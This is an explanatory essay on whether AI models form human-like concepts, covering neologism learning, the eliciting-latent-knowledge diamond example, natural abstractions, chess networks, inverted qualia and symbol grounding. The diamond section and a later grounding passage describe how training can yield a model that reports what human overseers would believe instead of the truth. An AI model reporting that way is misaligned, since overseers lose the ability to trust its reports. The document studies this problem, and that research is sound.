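One way to check an unfamiliar concept is to ask the model to describe it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the researchers trained new words for the model Gemma using only examples of seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or incorrect ones, without describing what the examples had in common. They then asked Gemma to describe each word or list synonyms for it.

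A model can easily make up a plausible description, so the researchers checked each one by its effect. In this test, called plug-in evaluation, they replaced the new word in a prompt with the model's description of it and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They expressed the result as a percentage of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. On average, the new words produced 92% of this difference, the long descriptions 83%, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. Some descriptions did much worse. For a word that made Gemma use "like" very often, the description produced only 32%, while the word itself produced 103%.

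A description can pass this test and still mislead a person. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word it had learned from single-sentence answers. Few people would guess what a "lack answer" is, but asking for one cut Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

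Gemma described the word for incorrect answers as meaning incomplete or incoherent ones, with cut-off sentences and missing words. People mean something different by "incorrect", since a fluent and complete answer can be wrong. A model that followed Gemma's description would probably still score high for incorrectness, because garbled answers are usually wrong too. Plug-in evaluation would miss the difference unless someone also measured how coherent the answers were.

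The researchers had also chosen the seven concepts themselves, so they knew what to measure. For a concept that no person has, they could still compare the answers the word produces with those its description produces, but only on qualities they had thought to measure.

### The guarded diamond

In all these studies, people could check the outcome by counting characters, comparing chess moves or scoring answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers what happens when people can't check whether a model's report is true.

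*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* summarises the main example, a diamond in a vault with automated defences. Engineers train one model, the predictor, to predict what the camera will show, given the video from the vault and a plan for operating the defences. They train another to find plans for which the predicted video ends with the diamond still in place. One such plan is to put a screen showing a diamond in front of the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the screen, and perhaps also that the diamond is gone. The engineers want to get this information out of the predictor.

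People could train a third model, a reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer the question "Is the diamond there?" They would train it on cases in which someone had watched the video and written down the answer. This could produce a reporter that translates what the predictor represents about the diamond, or one that works out what a person who watched the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

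| What happened | Translator | Simulator of people | People's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stayed in place | there | there | there |
| A robber took it in full view | gone | gone | gone |
| A robber took it and covered the camera clumsily | gone | gone | gone |
| A robber took it and put up a perfect fake picture | gone | there | there |

Suppose that the engineers use only cases like the first three, in which people can tell what happened. Both reporters give the correct answer every time, so each label is equally probable under either of them. The labels therefore multiply the odds between the two by

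1 × 1 × 1 × … = 1

A million more labels of this sort would add a million more ones.

Adding cases like the fourth to the training data makes the problem worse, because it favours the simulator over the translator. People can't tell that the picture is fake, so they label the diamond as present, and training penalises the translator for correctly reporting that it is missing. Ordinary labelling mistakes have the same effect. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, a perfect translator agrees with 9,900 of the labels, while a perfect simulator agrees with all of them.

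Better equipment helps only up to a point. If the engineers add a second camera that shows the back of the screen, people will label the fourth case correctly. But a reporter can also learn to simulate people who have two cameras, and it will then fail in any case where both cameras' images mislead people. Giving people more time to think or advice from another AI has the same limitation, because the reporter can simulate people who have had that help.

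The engineers could also stage thefts that they know about and the people who write the labels don't. This test can rule out a reporter that simulates the labellers, because it would answer "there" after a theft, but it can't rule out one that simulates the best-informed people available, in this case the engineers.

Which reporter emerges therefore depends on something other than the labels, such as which is easier to learn. Translation is easy if the predictor has a simple internal signal for whether the diamond is there. It could be very hard if the predictor represents the vault in terms that don't correspond to "diamond" or "there". The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

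Methods that find concepts without labels, like the one used on AlphaZero, avoid training a reporter to copy people's mistakes. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero* cites the researcher Collin Burns's argument that such methods should keep working on systems more capable than people. But if such a method found a direction that separated the first row of the table from the second and third, the direction could represent either the diamond's presence or what people would believe about it.

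### Would other systems find the same concepts?

Checking a model's concepts would be much easier if people already had most of them or could readily learn them. The natural abstraction hypothesis, proposed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason to expect this. Like the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, it holds that the world itself leads different learners to the same concepts.

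The main argument is that most details of a thing have no effect on anything far away from it. An engineer can predict the pressure in a sealed tank of gas from the tank's volume and the amount and temperature of the gas, without knowing where each molecule is. Any learner with limited memory benefits from keeping the few quantities that affect distant things and dropping the rest. Physics determines which quantities those are, so temperature should be as useful to an AI as it is to people. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post in support of the hypothesis, extends this to subjects that people don't yet understand, where a model should find the concepts that people would eventually have reached themselves.

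*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's representations and human chess concepts, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The grandmasters' progress also suggests that people can learn at least some of the concepts they lacked. However, the grandmasters studied only concepts that another network could learn from examples, so their results are little evidence about the 97.6% that failed this test.

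*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found less agreement in another network that plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The network may replace human concepts with its own as it approaches a decision. Or it may drop information it no longer needs to choose a move, as a player might stop thinking about the centre after spotting a checkmate.

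The supporters' post acknowledges a difficulty. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there, but it didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. A person who believed that the tower had moved would use that belief when asked about either the tower or Rome. The post suggests that a unified picture of the world may appear only in more capable systems, or that researchers have not yet found it.

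Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim instead expect models to move away from human concepts as they become more capable. They accept that models may have come closer to those concepts while catching up with people, but argue that a model that does what no person can do is likely to rely on concepts people don't have. This is compatible with the hypothesis if people can learn those concepts later, as the grandmasters seem to have done. But people who have to judge a model's plan today must do so before they have learned the concepts behind it.

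Even if the hypothesis is true, it doesn't solve the problem of the diamond. A predictor that models the vault would probably have a concept of where the diamond is. If it also models the people who watch the video, it would probably have a concept of where they believe the diamond is, because that helps predict what they do. Both are ordinary human concepts, and they agree in every case that people can check. To tell which of the two they had found in the predictor, engineers would need a case in which the concepts differ, and some way other than the video to find out where the diamond was.

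## If two systems have the same structure, do they understand the same thing?

Suppose that a model's similarities matched people's perfectly for every pair of things anyone thought to test, with no noise and no hidden cues. No comparison so far has come close to this, but it is the best result that similarity-based methods could give, so considering it shows the most they could prove.

### How many ways can the items be matched?

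A researcher has two tables of distances among three items, one from a person and one from a model, and the model's table has no labels. The more the distances differ from one another, the better the researcher can tell which item is which.

| Distances among the three items | Example | Perfect matches |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 5, 5, 5 | 6 |
| Two equal | 5, 5, 8 | 2 |
| All different | 5, 10, 11.2 | 1 |

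If all the distances are equal, any item can take any place, which gives 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 matches. If two are equal, one item is equally far from the other two, and those two can still swap places. Only one match works for the last row, which has the distances between rose, tulip and hammer in the toy networks. Unsupervised alignment worked on the 93 colours because their distances are uneven in this way.

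Even when there is only one perfect match, it shows only which items have the same place in the two tables. If three villages lay 5, 10 and 11.2 kilometres apart, exactly one match would pair each village with the rose, the tulip or the hammer, but a map of the villages would still not be about flowers.

### Could strawberries look green to someone else?

Locke's question about whether two people see colours differently is now called the inverted spectrum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* describes a person who has the colour experience when looking at strawberries that everyone else has when looking at grass, and vice versa. ("Qualia" are what experiences are like for the person who has them.) This person also learned to call strawberries red, so they would use the word as everyone else does.

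A spectrum inversion between two people would be undetectable only if their experiences differed in quality but had the same structure (Sundström 2002, *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*). Such an inversion is therefore like swapping two items in a table of distances without changing any of the distances.

Suppose that red, yellow, green and blue were the corners of a square, in that order. Of the 24 ways to rearrange them, 8 would preserve every distance, including one that swaps only red and green. But human colour space is less regular. According to *Explaining Colour Phenomenology*, people can perceive more differences between red and blue than between yellow and green. If we lengthen the red–blue side and shorten the yellow–green side, keeping the other two equal, only two arrangements still preserve every distance: the original, and one that swaps red with blue and yellow with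 green. Yellow is also the lightest of the four colours, which rules out the second.

Oxford University Press's *The Philosophical Problem of "Inverted Qualia"* has a simpler example. Someone with red and green inverted would see pink things as light green. People treat pink as a colour of its own but light green as a kind of green, so the inverted person might respond to pink things a little differently.

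*Explaining Colour Phenomenology* concludes that there seem to be enough such asymmetries to rule out any systematic inversion, though strictly they rule out only one that nobody could detect even in principle. A detectable inversion could still go unnoticed because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its notes, the differences in behaviour might be extremely subtle.

The asymmetries also count only against rearrangements of the usual human experiences. They don't rule out a creature whose entirely different experiences have the same uneven structure, or a system that has the structure and no experiences at all. The second possibility matters more for a language model. GPT-4's colour ratings make it unlikely that it has mixed up red and green, but they are no evidence that it experiences either colour.

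### Newman's objection

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued in 1927 that we can know only the structure of the external world. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected that this would be hardly any knowledge. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains the theorem behind his objection: any collection of things has relations with any given structure, as long as it contains the right number of things.

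We can give three teacups the same structure as the rose, the tulip and the hammer by assigning a number to each pair: 5 to the first and second cups, 10 to the first and third, and 11.2 to the second and third. In mathematics, such a list of pairs and numbers counts as a relation, even if it is arbitrary. So someone who knows only that some relation among three things has this structure has learned only that there are three things.

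The usual reply is that only some relations count, such as causal ones. The force with which one cup attracts another would count, but numbers that someone made up would not. This restriction makes the claim about structure informative again, but it concedes part of Newman's point, because knowing which relations are causal is more than knowing a structure. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* describes another reading of the dispute, on which knowing a structure means knowing how objects are related but not which objects they are, and such knowledge is far from trivial.

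Researchers who compare a model with a person face Newman's problem if they have too much freedom in choosing the relation. Kornblith and colleagues' proof gives an example, since a perfect score on the most flexible measures may show only that the systems had enough units. Distances between activations are less arbitrary, but researchers can still measure them in dozens of ways. The reply to Newman suggests choosing a measure that counts a difference in activity only if later processing depends on it, which researchers can test with interventions.

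Causal relations inside a system don't always determine what its states stand for. In Othello, the starting position and the rules stay the same if a player turns the board halfway round or reflects it in either diagonal. Including the original board, that gives four ways to match the squares in a network's internal board with real squares. A network that learned from random games could get every causal relation between squares right, but those relations wouldn't show which of two opposite corners an activation stood for. To find out, someone would have to know which corner the people who set up the training games called "a1".

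### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could have a meaning of their own, rather than one that people give them. The Chinese–Chinese dictionary example comes from this paper, and Harnad describes two versions of it. In the first, someone tries to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. This is hard, but people who decipher ancient languages manage something similar because they already know another language and the world it describes. In the second, the learner has no first language, and Harnad considers the task impossible.

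Unsupervised alignment resembles the first version. It can translate a model's unlabelled items into human terms because people already know what their own items are. That helps the researcher, but the model itself has no other, already meaningful system to compare with its own.

Harnad's solution was to connect the simplest words to the senses. A learner would develop, for example, a detector for the visual features that distinguish horses from other animals, and "horse" would name whatever set off the detector. The learner could then use these words to learn others. Someone who had learned "flower" and "thorn" through the senses could learn a good deal about "rose" from a description.

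In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the problem to language models. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and something outside language, in particular what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on language cannot learn that relation.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts in and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk easily, but when the other islander describes how to build a coconut catapult, it can only send back something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea for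 help, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

As a prediction about behaviour, this has not held up well, since later models give sensible advice about catapults. But the argument doesn't have to depend on the octopus making a mistake. Even if it always replied perfectly, we could still ask whether "coconut" means anything to it.

Bender and Koller also describe a model that learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They consider it absurd to expect such a model to say how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Schnaus and colleagues later matched ten picture categories to words without paired examples. That is much less than counting jumping dogs, but it shows that structure can supply some of the missing connection between words and pictures when a system has both, which a text-only model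 does not.

Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems that learn only by predicting text. They accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from data that people have labelled. Today's chatbots also learn from people's ratings of their answers.

### Is borrowed grounding enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model trained on text can have internal states that are about the world. They draw on theories that philosophers developed for animals and people, and set two conditions. One is that the state must carry information about what it is about, possibly through a long chain of causes. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think and talk about it because others have passed the information on. Text gives a model the same kind of indirect link.

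Second, the state must have the function of carrying that information. A heart has the function of pumping blood because hearts that did so helped earlier animals survive. Similarly, when raters prefer accurate answers, further training strengthens the states that help a model get facts right. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that training to predict text can be enough by itself to give states this function in narrow domains such as Othello. Such a history could also determine which corner of the board an activation stands for, because training kept the activation for its link with moves on one particular square.

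An untrained network could, by chance, have random weights identical to those of a trained model. The two would give the same answers and have the same internal activity, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say the untrained network's states would be about nothing, because they have no history. If they are right, no behavioural test, similarity score or probe can establish grounding by itself, because a researcher also needs to know how the model was made.

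On this view, a camera or a body would not by itself give an AI a new connection to the world. A language model that sends commands to a robot but never learns from the results would not gain one. In a later blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such a model with recent robot models, whose training selects internal states because they help the robot act successfully.

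They say that none of this amounts to understanding. Cells in the visual cortex can represent the edge of a table without understanding tables.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, because they rely on text that people have already grounded. Someone who writes that snow is white has usually seen and touched snow, and can be asked to defend the claim. The model learns only how people use the words. Even if one of the model's internal states tracks snow, Floridi and colleagues credit the writers for that link.

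The uranium example is a problem for Floridi and colleagues. They accept that a human author can be connected to Paris by reading reliable documents, so they need to explain why documents can't connect a model to Paris too. They answer that people also have direct experience of the world and take responsibility for what they say. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that a model's state isn't about Paris. They also say that robots lack grounding because they process representations of sensor data. But brains receive nerve signals, never snow itself, so the objection works only if experience makes the difference. Much of the dispute arises because the two sides ask different questions: Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what a state is about, while Floridi and colleagues also require experience and accountability.

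Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects directly to the second condition because the model's training is connected to the world only through the human raters. This objection is harder to answer because raters can reward only what they believe is accurate. The training may therefore select a state that tracks what raters will accept instead of the truth, as with the reporter and the diamond.

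### One state, several possible meanings

*The Concept of Representation in ML*, a paper from July 2026, is about a more general form of this difficulty and draws on Jerry Fodor's "disjunction problem". Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs whenever a person sees a dog, and also when the person sees a horse in poor light. The pattern could stand for dogs, in which case the horse caused a mistake, or for "dog, or horse in poor light", in which case there was no mistake. The causes alone don't determine which it stands for. They also don't determine whether the pattern stands for the dog or for something between the dog and the brain, such as the light the dog reflects.

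The same problem affects the labels researchers give to a model's features. Suppose a feature is active for 98 of 100 pictures of roses and 6 of 100 pictures of peonies. If it stands for roses, it was wrong eight times, but if it stands for "most roses, plus peonies of a certain shape", it may never have been wrong. The second label fits the data better, and researchers can always find a better-fitting label like this by adding every mistake to the definition. A theory based on correlation alone would therefore imply that no system ever gets anything wrong.

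One way to decide what a model's state represents is to look at its function. If training rewarded the model for telling roses from other flowers, its responses to peonies were mistakes. The philosopher Nicholas Shea adds that it matters how later parts of the system use the state. *The Concept of Representation in ML* therefore recommends tracing what a model's states do in particular tasks. Measures of alignment leave out what the states do, so they can't establish the Platonic Representation Hypothesis's claim that models represent reality.

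Function doesn't always single out one meaning, though. If the household robot learned from photographs that people had labelled, training rewarded it equally for detecting spoiled food and for detecting food that looks spoiled. Giving it better information may help show which it learned to detect. A person who takes a horse for a dog at dusk will usually withdraw the claim on coming closer, which would make no sense if they had meant "dog, or horse at dusk". Engineers could give the robot a laboratory test result and see whether it treats its earlier judgment as a mistake.

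There may also be no human phrase that describes what a model's state represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their blog post that the content of such states could be partly or wholly alien, because the model's training rewarded things that never mattered to people.

### Dominoes and prime numbers

Some researchers take a world model, such as the Othello network's internal board, as a sign of human-like understanding. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) define a world model as a representation of objects, their states, and the rules by which those states change. They argue that having one isn't enough to show human-like understanding, but they don't claim that AI can't understand.

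Their main example is a computer made of dominoes, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined. Each domino springs back up after falling, so signals can travel round loops and carry out a calculation. Someone enters the number 641 by laying out 641 dominoes, and the machine checks whether any smaller number other than 1 divides it. The dominoes on one track fall if it finds a divisor, and those on another track fall if it finds none.

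Suppose an onlooker asks why a domino on the first track never falls. A perfect simulation of the dominoes could show that its neighbour never fell, that the neighbour's neighbour never fell, and so on back to the start. This is correct, but it misses the reason, which is that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi add one case from mathematics and one from physics. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people don't feel they understand a proof until they see why its steps come in that order, even if they have checked each one. Similarly, someone can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

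One could reply that a world model can include abstract states, such as "the input is prime," as well as the dominoes. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can be a state, a defender of the theory can explain away every failure by adding another state, so the theory can't be refuted.

This resembles Newman's objection, and a similar restriction helps to answer it. The general claim that understanding consists of some world model or other may be impossible to refute, but a claim about a particular network can be refuted. Suppose researchers think they have found a state for "prime". They could test the network with 639, which is odd but divisible by 3. If the state responded to 639, it might only be tracking odd numbers. They could also alter the state and see whether the network's prediction about the last domino changes, or check whether the network uses the same state for a prime-testing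 machine made of water pipes. A network that passed all these tests would have grasped something that a simulation of falling dominoes leaves out.

The domino case therefore shows that an accurate world model can be the wrong one for answering a question, but not that understanding requires something other than a world model. The other two cases are harder to describe as states of a world, because they concern what a step or a theory is for. But they set a high standard. Gupta and Pruthi mention a one-sentence proof by Don Zagier that many mathematicians can check but struggle to understand, so a model that failed to understand it would have the same difficulty as many people.

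### What Mary learns

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room but knows every physical fact about colour and how people see it. He argued in 1982 that when she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she learns something new, which is what it is like to see red. Some philosophers reply that she gains only abilities, such as recognising red at a glance or imagining it. Jackson later gave up the argument.

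Whoever is right, Mary's case separates knowledge about colour from the experience of it. Suppose she had taken the test with the 93 colours while still in her room, working from the codes as GPT-4 did. Since she knows exactly how people see colours, she could have given a typical viewer's ratings for all 93. She could give the same ratings after leaving, so the test would measure knowledge she already had in the room. So would questions about why polar bears are white or what a colour metaphor means. People born blind also show, though less completely, that such knowledge doesn't require the experience.

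A perfect score from a model would likewise be good evidence that it knows how colours are related for people, but no evidence about whether it experiences them. Researchers could also test the abilities in the philosophers' reply, by showing Mary coloured patches without codes and seeing whether she learns to name them. But a multimodal model can also name colours in pictures, and its success would be no evidence about whether it experiences them.

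If a scan showed that Mary's visual cortex had begun to respond to red things as other people's do, researchers would have good reason to think she now sees red as other people do, because her brain is built like theirs and they can say what they see. Researchers can't reason this way about a language model. Its activity may have the same pattern of similarities as a brain's, but nobody knows whether that pattern is what makes the brain's activity an experience.
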